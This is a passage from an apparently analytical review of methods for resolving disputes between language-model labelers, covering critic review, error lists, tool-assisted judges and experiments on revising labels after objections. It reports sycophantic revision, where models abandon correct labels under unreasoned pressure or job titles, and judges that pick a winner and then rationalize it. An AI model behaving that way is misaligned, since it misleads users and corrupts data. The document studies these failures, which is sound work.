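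These counts probably overstate the critic's performance, because the researchers wrote its prompt after studying the same labels. The first prompt was also at a disadvantage because the researchers recognized meta-discussion as a problem only during the audit, so the critic applied a rule that the first prompt had never clearly stated. Dunivin and colleagues don't report what happens when the first prompt contains the error list. It might have prevented many of the errors without a second pass, as the early warning did in the tests by Yin and colleagues.

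### Precision, recall and positive-only review

Precision is the share of a labeler's positive labels that are right. Recall is the share of the truly positive items that the labeler finds. F1 combines the two in one score, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision over the four codes rose from 63% to 87% on the audited labels. To estimate F1 for the whole collection, Dunivin and colleagues labeled another 150 randomly chosen emails and combined them with the audit. They report that F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for Mentor Engagement, from 0.52 to 0.69 for Technical and Market, and by 0.04 or 0.05 for the other two codes.

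The two large gains in F1 are inconsistent with the other published figures. A critic that sees only positive labels can remove a wrong yes, but it can't raise recall because it never sees the emails that the first pass missed. The published figures imply that the first pass found about 60% of the emails that deserved the Mentor Engagement code. At that recall, even a flawless critic would reach an F1 of only 0.75, below the reported 0.79. For Technical and Market, the maximum is about 0.64, but the reported F1 is 0.69. Small numbers are probably the cause, since GPT-4o marked only five to seven of the 150 emails as positive for each of these codes. The rise in precision is much better supported than the size of the rise in F1.

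Reviewing only positives makes sense when positives are rare. GPT-4o labeled about 15% of cases positive, so the critic could skip the other 85%. Dunivin and colleagues recommend a generous first pass that misses few true positives and leaves the critic to remove the false ones. For common codes, they suggest also sampling the negatives. If misses are frequent, a critic can review the negatives under the reverse rule, changing a negative to a positive whenever the text contains at least one valid ground.

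When two labelers answer a yes/no question, positive-only review covers every disagreement, because one of them must have said yes. If the critic upholds that yes, it also corrects the other labeler's miss. This advantage wouldn't be visible in a study of one labeler. The review still can't correct items that both labelers missed.

### Search results and running code

Sometimes the labeler makes no mistake with the text it is given, but that text doesn't contain enough information. Some of the covenants missed in Gun's study were in passages the models never received, so only a search of the whole annual report could have found them.

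*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tests giving outside evidence to models that choose the better of two answers. The system first selects the tools that suit the answers. A fact-checking tool splits an answer into individual claims and searches the web for each one, while two other tools run code to test programs or check calculations. A final model call uses the results to pick the better answer. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary labeler instead.

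| Test | Labeler without tools | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, short prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

On factual answers, a better prompt achieved most of the apparent benefit of searching the web. The detailed prompt had GPT-4o write its own answer before comparing the other two, and this alone recovered 15 of the 18 points.

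The programming result is harder to dismiss, but the test was unusual. The labeler without tools scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The right solutions came from an existing dataset and the wrong ones from GPT-4, and the labelers seem to have preferred GPT-4's style. Running the code gave them evidence that didn't depend on style.

Tools can also lower accuracy. On easy programming problems, where GPT-4-class labelers were already above 97%, accuracy fell by as much as nine points, perhaps because the code checks introduced errors. On hard math problems, the detailed prompt without tools beat every version with them. Findeis and colleagues also examined 30 failures by hand. In nine, the system had picked the wrong tool, for instance by checking facts when the issue was whether the model should have refused to answer. In 18, the labeler was wrong with and without the tools.

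In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained judges to write and run code while comparing answers, and to learn when to use it. The judges earn full credit only if the verdict is right and the code runs without errors. On safety and general helpfulness questions, they lose credit for using code. They beat other reasoning judges by up to 7.7% at choosing between two answers, but the comparison is between different models, so it doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the training.

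Accurate evidence helps only if the labeler changes its answer in response. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on revising short texts to meet requirements such as an exact word count. After each attempt, a program listed exactly which requirements the text still violated. With up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hitting a word count is harder than switching a label, so these figures don't apply directly to labeling. They suggest, though, that a strong labeler will mostly act on a correct critique, and that a small one may need checking even when the evidence is good.

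### Training a judge to write critiques

In preference training, a reward model is the model that rates answers. Older reward models output only a score, while critique-generating ones first write an assessment and then base their score or verdict on it. *MM-RLHF* (2025) describes a version for images and text in which one component learns from human annotations to write critiques and another computes the score from the critique.

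Training usually rewards these judges for the verdict alone. With only two answers to choose from, a judge with poor reasons will still be right about half the time, and training then reinforces the poor reasons.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by comparing judges' reasons with those of human experts. In one example, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 both picked the answer that the experts preferred. But o3-mini praised the answer's emoji and its heading, which promised ads under 100 characters, and matched none of the experts' four reasons. The larger o3 counted the characters and matched three of the reasons.

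The researchers then trained the same starting models in two ways. One method rewarded only correct verdicts, and the other multiplied that reward by a score for how well the model's reasons matched the experts'. Averaged over two benchmarks, the smaller judge scored 76.8% with verdict-only training and 82.9% when its reasons were also scored. The larger judge scored 80.3% and 84.6%, respectively.

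Verdict-only training also made the critiques worse. The judge recovered 25% of the expert reasons before training and 21% after it, whereas rewarding the reasons raised the share to 37%. Verdict-only training also increased the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other, from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. Rewarding only the reasons failed too, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

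Expert critiques are expensive, so *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used human critiques for only 12,000 of its 60,000 training pairs. A helper model learned from these critiques to list the points that a good critique of any given pair should cover. During training, the judge earned a bonus for covering those points correctly, but only when its verdict was right. A judge based on Gemma 3 12B averaged 70.3% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4% for verdict-only training. Removing only the bonus raised the share of right verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17% to 26%, according to GPT-5.5. Simply imitating the human critiques worked less well, and it lowered a smaller judge's accuracy by 1.5 points.

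Critics that revise an existing answer need training that accounts for both the wrong answers they correct and the right answers they spoil. In *ReCrit* (2026), a critic rewarded for the final answer to science questions corrected 3.9% of the answers and spoiled 3.7%, for almost no net gain. When the reward depended on whether the critic had corrected or spoiled an answer, it corrected 7.5% and spoiled 3.3%. Most of this improvement came from finding more errors, which untrained critics tend to miss. Later additions to the training brought the net gain to 9.0 points. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) found something similar in mathematics, where adding a reward for accurate critiques raised the share of faulty steps that the model caught from 31.6% to 57.3%.

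### The same judge with and without a critique

Most people who run labelers can't retrain them, so it matters whether an off-the-shelf judge is more accurate when it writes a critique before its verdict. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested two fairly small judges with three formats: critique then verdict, verdict alone, and verdict then critique. In five of eight settings, accuracy was highest when the critique came after the verdict and so couldn't influence it. The researchers suspect that writing a bad critique first can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. Their reference labels were majority votes of three stronger models, so accuracy here measures agreement with those models more than correctness.

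Several other studies varied how much a judge reasons before it answers. They bear on how much more thinking can achieve without new evidence, though the judges were not reviewing earlier labels. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in three small Qwen3 models. Reasoning helped most on math and coding, where a judge can check the steps. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions and sometimes hurt, partly because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that reasoning usually helped with comparing legal answers, which also involves a lot of checking.

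The effect of more reasoning depends on the judge as much as on the task. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with the reference verdicts 72% of the time with minimal reasoning and 84% with the most. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement stayed at 84.0% when it used four times as much reasoning, which also raised the cost. Ten of its 200 verdicts changed, but the gains and losses in agreement canceled out.

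That much change in verdicts is normal even without a critique. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents that operate computers, found that rerunning the same judge on the same input flipped 6 to 9% of verdicts. This is one more reason to compare any critique with plain relabeling.

### Building an error list from past disputes

An error list is the most practical of these options for someone with no training budget and no outside source to consult. Past disputes that a person has already settled are a good place to find the errors.

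Suppose a moderation team has 200 such disputes. It should split them at random before anyone reads them, and set 100 aside for testing. For each of the other 100, someone reads the item, the wrong label and the labeler's stated reason, then writes a line on what went wrong. An error behind 5% of disputes will appear about five times, often enough to recognize. The notes might show that the labeler often mistakes exaggeration for a threat, or attributes a quoted threat to the person quoting it.

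The team then writes each frequent error into the critic's prompt as a short clause, with an example and a note on when the clause does not apply. The clause on quotations might add that quoting a threat with approval still counts. Dunivin and colleagues advise starting with very few error types and adding narrower ones only for mistakes that recur, because a prompt that tries to cover every odd case makes the model less reliable. A team can also borrow some general checks. Wang and colleagues list seven flaws in a judge's reasons, including citing no evidence, commenting only on style, and drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow.

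In some disputes, the instructions or the person who settled the dispute will be at fault. After the audit, Dunivin and colleagues tightened their coding rules and corrected some of the experts' labels. If the policy doesn't cover quoted threats, the remedy is to fix the policy for both labelers rather than have a critic correct one of them.

The 100 disputes kept aside show whether the list works on items that weren't used to write it. For each clause, the team should count how many wrong labels the critic corrects and how many right ones it makes wrong, and drop any clause that causes more errors than it fixes. It should also try the same list in the first prompt, without a critic. If that works as well, the team is paying for a critic it doesn't need. Once the team edits the list based on these results, the 100 disputes are no longer a fair test, so it needs new ones for the next version.

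A list drawn only from disputes can't include a mistake that both labelers always make together. The audit of the Apache emails avoided this problem by sampling positive labels whether or not anyone had questioned them. Adding a few dozen items the labelers agreed on to the reading pile gives the team some chance of finding such a mistake. The critic then has to review agreed labels too.

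## Revising after seeing the other labeler's answer

The simplest way to use the other labeler's answer is to show it to the first labeler, with or without the reasons for it, and ask for a final label. That answer already exists for every disputed item, whereas error lists take work to build, and searching the web or running code suits only some kinds of label.

The other labeler's answer is evidence. In the 1,000-item example, A is right on 83% of all items but only 45% of the disputed ones, so learning that B disagrees should roughly halve A's confidence. But A shouldn't switch every time, because B is right on only 40% of the disputed items, and always switching would lower A's accuracy to B's.

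So the exchange helps only if A yields more often when B is right than when A is right. Suppose A yields on 30% of the disputes where it is right and on 60% of those where B is right. A then loses 27 correct labels and gains 48, and overall accuracy rises from 83.0% to 85.1%.

Models tend to keep an answer because it is their own, but they also tend to change a label because someone objected, whether or not the objection is sound. Both tendencies interfere with revision, and the second is called sycophantic revision.

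### The "Are you sure?" experiments

The early experiments used a bare objection. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), models answered classification questions and were then challenged. Every model changed its answer more often when it had been wrong than when it had been right, so the challenge prompted some useful reconsideration, but accuracy still fell. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result: models reversed their answers about 46% of the time, and accuracy dropped by an average of 17%.

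Both findings can be true because a mostly accurate labeler has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix, as the revision formula shows. The same challenge might therefore help on disputed items, where the labeler starts out less accurate.

The drop in accuracy depended on the wording and the task. It was almost three times as large with the most damaging wording as with the least damaging, and nearly eight times as large on a legal task as on a task about logical fallacies.

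Preference training is one likely cause of sycophantic revision. According to earlier research that Alnasser and colleagues cite, human raters are partly responsible because they can favor an agreeable answer over an accurate one.

In their own experiment, Alnasser and colleagues gave 14 models 2,310 scripted challenges, such as "That's completely false", without giving reasons. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18% and abandoned it in 15%. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Agreeable wording was a poor sign that a model had changed its claim. The models validated the user in 85% of replies, and they kept their claim in 59% of the replies where they apologized. Anyone collecting revised labels should therefore have the labeler put its final label in a fixed field, and should ignore phrases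 like "you're right" in the surrounding text.

### Stubbornness and deference in the same model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured both tendencies at once in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google. The model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then described an adviser, another language model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The adviser's answer matched Gemma's, opposed it, or was blanked out. The researchers made up the adviser, which let them choose what it said.

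In half of the runs, the model could see its own first answer. In the other half, the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". They calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the two options, so the conversation contained no earlier statement of confidence that could influence the model later.

The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its original answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the answer was visible, the model changed it only after receiving opposing advice, which it followed in 39.2% of cases, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. Seeing its original answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by 21 percentage points, though the answer contained no new information.

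The model wasn't simply copying. In a separate test that asked which of two numbers was even, the researchers swapped in a wrong first answer, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time.

When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, seeing the answer no longer made the model less likely to change it. The rate of changes was 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. This suggests presenting a labeler's own label as somebody else's. However, the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have made changes more likely. Yin and colleagues found that changing the stated source of a verdict made almost no difference to their results, so this approach needs testing on the labeler in question.

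To judge whether the model gave opposing advice too much weight, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If a model has confidence *p* in one of two answers, and an adviser who is right with probability *q* picks the other, then

new confidence = *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*].

Under Bayes' rule, a model that is 80% confident in its answer should drop to 63% when a 70% accurate adviser disagrees, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its original answer, disagreement lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as the rule prescribes. In this example, that would take it from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers. When Gemma could see its answer, the ratio was 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the boost in confidence from seeing it. Advice that agreed with Gemma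 had close to the right effect, with a ratio of 1.095.

The rule also implies that a model should switch only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. The model switched at much higher levels of confidence when its answer was hidden:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch when confidence is below | Usually switched when confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
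| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The most striking result is in the first row, where the adviser was right only half the time on two-option questions. The model was told in the prompt that 50% was chance, but it still usually followed the advice unless it was more than 77% confident.

Larger models behaved in broadly the same way, but the balance between the two tendencies varied:

| Model | Followed opposing advice, own answer hidden | Followed opposing advice, own answer visible |
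|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

In the smaller Gemma, the two errors nearly canceled out when its answer was visible. After opposing advice, its confidence was on average about 9 points higher than Bayes' rule prescribes, compared with 30 points too low when its answer was hidden. GPT-4o's confidence was still 25 points too low when its answer was visible. Leaving a labeler's own label in the conversation may therefore reduce overreaction to opposing advice in one model and do almost nothing in another.

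### Judges under scripted objections

Unlike latitude questions, which test memory, most labeling requires judgment. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine frontier models on 14 judging tasks. The models judged whether content was safe or toxic, whether a person or an AI had written a text, and how much a chatbot hedged or refused on political questions. Each task had a two-option version and a five-point version. The researchers chose mostly borderline items because judges were likely to be unsure about them.

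After each verdict, a scripted objection argued for the opposite one. The following shares of verdicts changed after a single objection:

| Objection | Two-option verdicts | Five-point ratings |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% | 5.8% |
| A counterargument credited to an expert | 21.5% | 6.2% |
| Three arguments credited to independent reviewers | 32.3% | 22.0% |

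Some of the gap between the two columns comes from the definition of a change. A rating normally had to move by at least two points to count, so a judge that shifted from 4 to 3 was counted as unchanged. The gap narrowed when the objections continued for ten turns. Two-option verdicts also tended to move toward the stricter label, such as "unsafe", while five-point ratings tended to move toward the more lenient end. Someone who merges labels from both formats could mistake these opposite shifts for a real difference between items.

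Between 56% and 63% of the label changes judges made under scripted objections moved away from the reference label. The changes significantly improved the labels in only three of the 60 combinations of dataset, scale and type of pressure, all on five-point scales. Judges changed their labels far more often, and usually for the worse, when another model tailored each objection to their last reply.

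The paper's figures don't quite support its conclusion that sycophancy consistently overpowers accurate reassessment, because the share of harmful changes depends on how many verdicts were right to begin with. Suppose 60% of changes are harmful. If the judges started at 60% accuracy, they were changing right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, which shows no discernment. If they started at 70%, they were changing wrong verdicts about 1.6 times as often as right ones. On a set of two-option disputes where a judge was right only 45% of the time, the same selectivity would produce a net gain in accuracy.

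The experiment also included an objection to every verdict, so the presence of an objection was no evidence that a verdict was wrong. In a real dispute, an objection arises because another labeler independently reached a different answer.

The models differed widely in how often they changed their verdicts. Averaged over the four scripts, one objection changed 32% of GPT-5's verdicts but only 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Across all tasks and types of pressure, Grok-4.1 Reasoning kept its verdict 81% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 80% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79%, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 42% for GPT-5. The top three were the only models run with reasoning switched on, so the ranking may owe as much to that setting as to the models. A model that rarely changes its verdicts isn't necessarily more accurate, since it also keeps the wrong ones.

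Rerunning a judge doesn't show how it will respond to an objection. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest of the nine judges when the researchers repeated a question or made trivial changes to the prompt, changing 2% of its verdicts. Grok-4.1 Reasoning was the least steady, changing 9%, but it was the least likely to change its verdict under pressure.

A better predictor was how strongly the nine judges agreed before anyone objected. The larger the majority, the less often a verdict on that item changed, with an average rank correlation of magnitude 0.59. Using agreement across repeated runs of the same judge instead gave a correlation of 0.42. Verdicts also changed more often where human annotators had disagreed. On one safety dataset, an objection attributed to three independent reviewers changed 27% of two-option verdicts where the annotators had been unanimous and 37% where they had split.

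Scripted objections changed a smaller share of verdicts on an unfiltered sample from the same safety dataset than on the borderline items, by 5 to 13 percentage points. This supports the earlier suspicion that a labeler gives up its labels, including right ones, more easily on disputed items. If so, rates measured on ordinary items will be too low for disputed ones.

### When the other answers are right and when they are wrong

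A fair test has to include correct objections as well as mistaken ones. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) reports such a test on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question, saw short messages from six simulated peers, and answered again. Each message gave the letter of an answer but no reasons.

In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models changed 15.6% of their right answers to wrong ones in this condition and 62.9% when all six peers agreed on the same wrong answer. They changed 32.7% of their wrong answers to right ones in the baseline and 51.5% when all six peers gave the right answer.

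Qu and colleagues emphasize that the first increase (47 points) is much larger than the second (19 points). The baseline exaggerates that contrast because the right answer already had the most votes in it. The final rates are a better guide to what would happen in a dispute. Suppose a labeler is right on half of its disputes, and the peers are right on the other half. Putting 62.9% and 51.5% into the revision formula gives

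0.5 × (1 − 0.629) + 0.5 × 0.515 = 0.443.

Accuracy on the disputes falls from 50% to about 44%. Ignoring the peers or always following them would have left it at 50%, so the revisions were worse than either simple rule. The average hides large differences between the models:

| Model | Harmful revision, all peers wrong | Beneficial revision, all peers right | Accuracy after revision, starting from 50% |
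|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% | 39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% | 40% |

Qwen adopted its peers' answer almost every time, so its accuracy ended up close to theirs. Gemma rarely changed its answer, and its changes were usually for the worse. Mistral and Llama changed about 44% of their answers even when all six peers said only that they were unsure, so some of their harmful revisions came from answering the question a second time rather than from peer pressure.

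This pattern is a warning, because it shows that a model can respond strongly to other answers without being any good at telling which ones to accept. The numbers don't predict how two current labelers would behave, since six unanimous peers put more pressure on a model than one does, and the models tested were small and old.

Qu and colleagues offer two explanations for the asymmetry. Because the peers gave no reasons, their agreement might have made a model doubt a right answer without helping it solve a problem it had gotten wrong. The questions a model first got wrong were also probably harder, which would limit how much the peers could help.

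Their follow-up analysis suggests another reason. The models changed their wrong answers about 73% of the time when all the peers were right, and changed their right answers 64% of the time when the peers were wrong. But a fifth of the wrong answers turned into a different wrong answer that no peer had given. With only two possible labels, changing a wrong label always gives the right one, so the loss might shrink or disappear.

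When models had given a wrong answer and their peers agreed on a different wrong answer, the models switched to the peers' answer 57% of the time. In labeling, this would turn a dispute in which neither labeler is right into a shared error, which adjudication would miss.

A request to reflect did not solve the problem. After the second answer, the researchers asked models to reconsider the whole conversation and decide whether the peers should influence them. They also tested a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning in both rounds. These results include runs in which one peer had a job title, so the starting rates differ slightly:

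| Prompt | Harmful revision, all peers wrong | Beneficial revision, all peers right | Accuracy after revision, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.9% | 52.7% | 44% |
| Reflection afterwards | 41.2% | 33.4% | 46% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.5% | 32.5% | 48% |

Both prompts mainly made the models more reluctant to change their answers, which moved accuracy back toward the 50% they would have had without seeing the peers. Reflection was slightly selective, reversing 41% of the harmful changes made after seeing wrong peer answers and 28% of the beneficial changes made after seeing right ones. Step-by-step reasoning gave the models an argument for their original answer, which helped if the argument was sound but otherwise led them to keep a wrong answer.

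Job titles such as "research director" had a smaller effect. When the peers were divided, giving one of them a title raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and slightly lowered beneficial revision. Adding more titles moved the models further toward the answer those peers endorsed, right or wrong. But each extra title also added a peer to that side, so this part of the experiment can't separate the effect of the titles from the effect of how many peers agreed.

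### Exchanges on labeling tasks

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had five models and a group of crowdworkers revise their own labels and each other's. The tasks included rating the sentiment of movie reviews from 1 to 10 and matching a multiple-choice math answer with the reasoning that best explained it.

Models changed other models' labels more often than their own, but the results were no better. On the movie ratings, almost every pairing of models made the ratings worse. On the math task, only the strongest model, DeepSeek-R1, improved labels from most sources, and it improved them most when the source was much weaker. The same pattern would appear if DeepSeek-R1 ignored the other label and substituted its own. Before using such an exchange, it makes sense to check whether keeping the stronger labeler's first label works as well.

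The models were better at recognizing their own mistakes in math than in movie ratings. When they reconsidered their own labels, they changed wrong math labels 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but wrong movie ratings only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones. Models may therefore find it hardest to yield only when they are wrong on questions of tone and sentiment, where labelers often disagree.

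Crowdworkers did better than the models. They improved labels, or at least did not make them worse, for nearly every source on every task, even when the source was more accurate than they were. The second prompt may have put the models at a disadvantage, because it asked them to agree or disagree with another annotator. When Tao and colleagues told the models to revise a rating only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and still lost some accuracy, but less than before.

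They also tested truthful objections by telling a model when it had chosen the wrong option out of four, but not which option was right. The five models corrected between 17% and 41% of their errors, while guessing at random among the other three options would have corrected 33%. Telling a labeler only that someone disagrees is therefore little help when there are more than two possible labels. Showing it the other label at least gives it a specific answer to check.

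Seeing other labels does not always produce agreement. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models and one person describe the main argument of 40 public comments on a US food-assistance rule. Each then saw the other labels and could revise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each changed nine labels, always to an argument that another model had named. Mistral Medium and Llama 3.3 each changed 17, and 12 of Llama's changes introduced an argument that no model had named. For one short comment about access to healthy food, the number of different readings rose from two to four.

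The person changed 21 of the 40 labels, but had also seen the models' revised answers, so the comparison is uneven. Najera and colleagues did not measure whether the changes improved the labels, and they argue that many comments support several reasonable readings. For free-form labels like these, giving labelers a fixed list of arguments would probably increase agreement more than having them exchange answers. When the researchers supplied such a list, the share of comments on which all four models agreed rose from 1.4% to 29.9%. Higher agreement did not make the labels reliably accurate, since the models chose the right argument between 41% and 70% of the time when measured against human labels.

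### Confidence after a revision

In the experiment with six peers, models rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Their ratings fell by about half a point after they changed an answer to match unanimous peers. The drop was nearly the same whether the new answer was right or wrong, so it would not help anyone decide which revisions to keep.

Stated confidence may also be a poor guide to whether a label is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) compares models' stated confidence with the probabilities they assign to their answers, and finds that the probabilities follow the evidence and correctness, while stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer. A labeler that has just defended its label against an objection could therefore report high confidence simply because it has decided to keep the label. The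 probabilities would be more informative, but *Jagged Judges* notes that many providers of frontier models no longer reveal them.

### Setting up the exchange

Take the post about throwing cinema talkers into the sea, which one labeler marked as forbidden and the other as borderline. A reasonable prompt for the first labeler would be:

"Below are the policy, the post, your label and reasons, and another labeler's different label and reasons. In past disputes, you were each right about equally often. Quote the words in the policy and the post that decide between the labels. Then give a final label. Change your label only if you can name the mistake in it."

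Seeing the other labeler's reasons gives the first labeler something to check, whereas the peer experiment showed only the answer letters. The sentence about past disputes should be true, and it should describe disputes rather than overall accuracy. In the running example, B is right 82% of the time overall but on only 40% of the disputes, so quoting the 82% would make switching look like a better choice than it is. Job titles and claims about expert consensus are best left out, since models defer to them whether or not the label is right. If the prompt doesn't say which label is the model's own, the task becomes judging, which is a separate method.

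Planted objections can show how selectively a labeler revises its answers. The team takes items with reference labels and shows the labeler an opposing label on each one, with a plausible argument. The planted label is right exactly when the labeler's original label was wrong. If the labeler switches about equally often whether the planted label is right or wrong, its revisions are sycophantic and don't help identify the correct label. The items should be difficult, because labelers change their answers less often on easy ones.

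A team can also show each labeler the other's answer at the same time and accept a result only when one labeler switches and the other doesn't. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each labeler independently switches 30% of the time when right and 60% when wrong. Only the wrong labeler switches in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of disputes, and only the right one switches in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. This settles 54% of disputes, 78% of them correctly. In the rest, both labelers keep their labels or both switch, and the item goes to a judge or a person.

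The same rule performs badly with labelers that give way more often when right than when wrong. In the peer experiment, labelers gave way an average of 62.9% of the time when right and 51.5% when wrong. At those rates, the rule would settle half of the disputes and get only 39% of those right.

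## Putting both labels before a judge

Another way to settle a disagreement is to show a judge both labels and ask which is right. The judge can be one of the two labelers in a fresh conversation, or a third model. Unlike a labeler that sees the opposing label as an objection, the judge doesn't have to decide whether to back down.

### The procedure

For the post about cinema talkers, the judge's prompt could be:

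"Below are the policy, the post, and two proposed labels with reasons. Either label may be right, or both may be wrong. Quote the words in the policy and the post that decide the matter. Then answer label 1, label 2, another label from the policy, or cannot tell."

The prompt shouldn't reveal which model wrote which label, and the two sets of reasons should be about equally long. The judge must be able to choose another label because both labels may be wrong, as in Peerify. Items marked "cannot tell" go to a fallback, such as a person.

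The judge should see each dispute twice, with the labels in opposite orders, because many judges favor a label for its position. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. Swapping the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts from the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 11.7 to 14.7% of verdicts from four MiniMax models. The more accurate judges were also more consistent. Padding an answer with harmless filler also swayed the judges, especially the smallest, so the reasons given for each label should be equally long.

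Showing a judge the two labels in both orders identifies the verdicts that depend only on the order, though it doesn't make the judge more accurate. Suppose a judge sees each of 100 disputes once, with the labels in random order, and gets 70 right, but 15 of its verdicts depend only on the order. It gets about half of those 15 right by luck, so it must be right on about 62.5 of the other 85, or 74%. Judging in both orders lets a team keep those 85 verdicts and send the 15 elsewhere. Some reversals will be noise, since judges also change a few verdicts when they see the same prompt again.

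A reply that the program can't read should count as no verdict. In another of their experiments, Yang, Hou and Yang had two judges argue for up to three rounds, and their program recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. Accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points between the first verdict and the last. Because the program didn't save the raw replies, nobody can tell how much of that gain came from the argument and how much from first verdicts that the program couldn't read.

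### The same argument as a rebuttal or side by side

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested directly whether a model handles a disagreement better as a judge than as the party being challenged. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets, with step-by-step reasoning. For each model, the researchers picked between about 330 and 590 questions that some other model had answered differently. They aimed for the original answer to be right in half of the pairs, and it was right in 40 to 50% of them. Whenever the original answer was wrong, the opposing one was right.

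Each model then received the opposing argument in two formats. In the rebuttal version, the argument was the user's next message, and the model had to weigh it against its own analysis and give a final answer. In the side-by-side version, the same model saw the question and both answers in a single prompt and chose the more accurate one. The judge in this experiment was therefore always one of the two original labelers.

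The last column below applies the revision formula to the two rates, assuming the model is initially right in half of its disputes. Each cell gives the rebuttal figure, then the side-by-side figure.

| Model | Adopted the opposing answer when it was wrong | Adopted the opposing answer when it was right | Accuracy, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% / 22.3% | 45.6% / 41.1% | 59.1% / 59.4% |
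| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% / 13.4% | 49.0% / 39.7% | 62.8% / 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% / 16.3% | 48.1% / 39.7% | 63.7% / 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% / 56.1% | 80.3% / 73.6% | 56.9% / 58.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% / 35.7% | 46.6% / 54.5% | 59.9% / 59.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% / 43.4% | 91.6% / 69.7% | 55.7% / 63.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% / 25.7% | 80.6% / 55.6% | 65.5% / 65.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% / 35.5% | 89.1% / 71.3% | 61.2% / 67.9% |

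Every model except GPT-4o mini yielded more often to a rebuttal than in the side-by-side format. Side by side, models kept more of their right answers but also more of their wrong ones, so accuracy rose much less than yielding fell. Average accuracy was 62.3% side by side and 60.6% after a rebuttal. That whole difference comes from Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, which yielded to almost any challenge. The other six models averaged 61.2% side by side and 61.3% after a rebuttal.

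Kim and Khashabi advise anyone who wants to correct a model to start a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation task. The advice is sensible for a model that yields easily and has little downside for other models, but it probably won't improve many labels.

The researchers also varied the rebuttal. A formal version gave all of the opposing model's reasoning, half of it, or only its answer. Three casual versions imitated an ordinary user. Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

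| How the opposing answer arrived | Adopted when wrong | Adopted when right | Accuracy, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Formal, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 60.6% |
| Formal, half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 58.8% |
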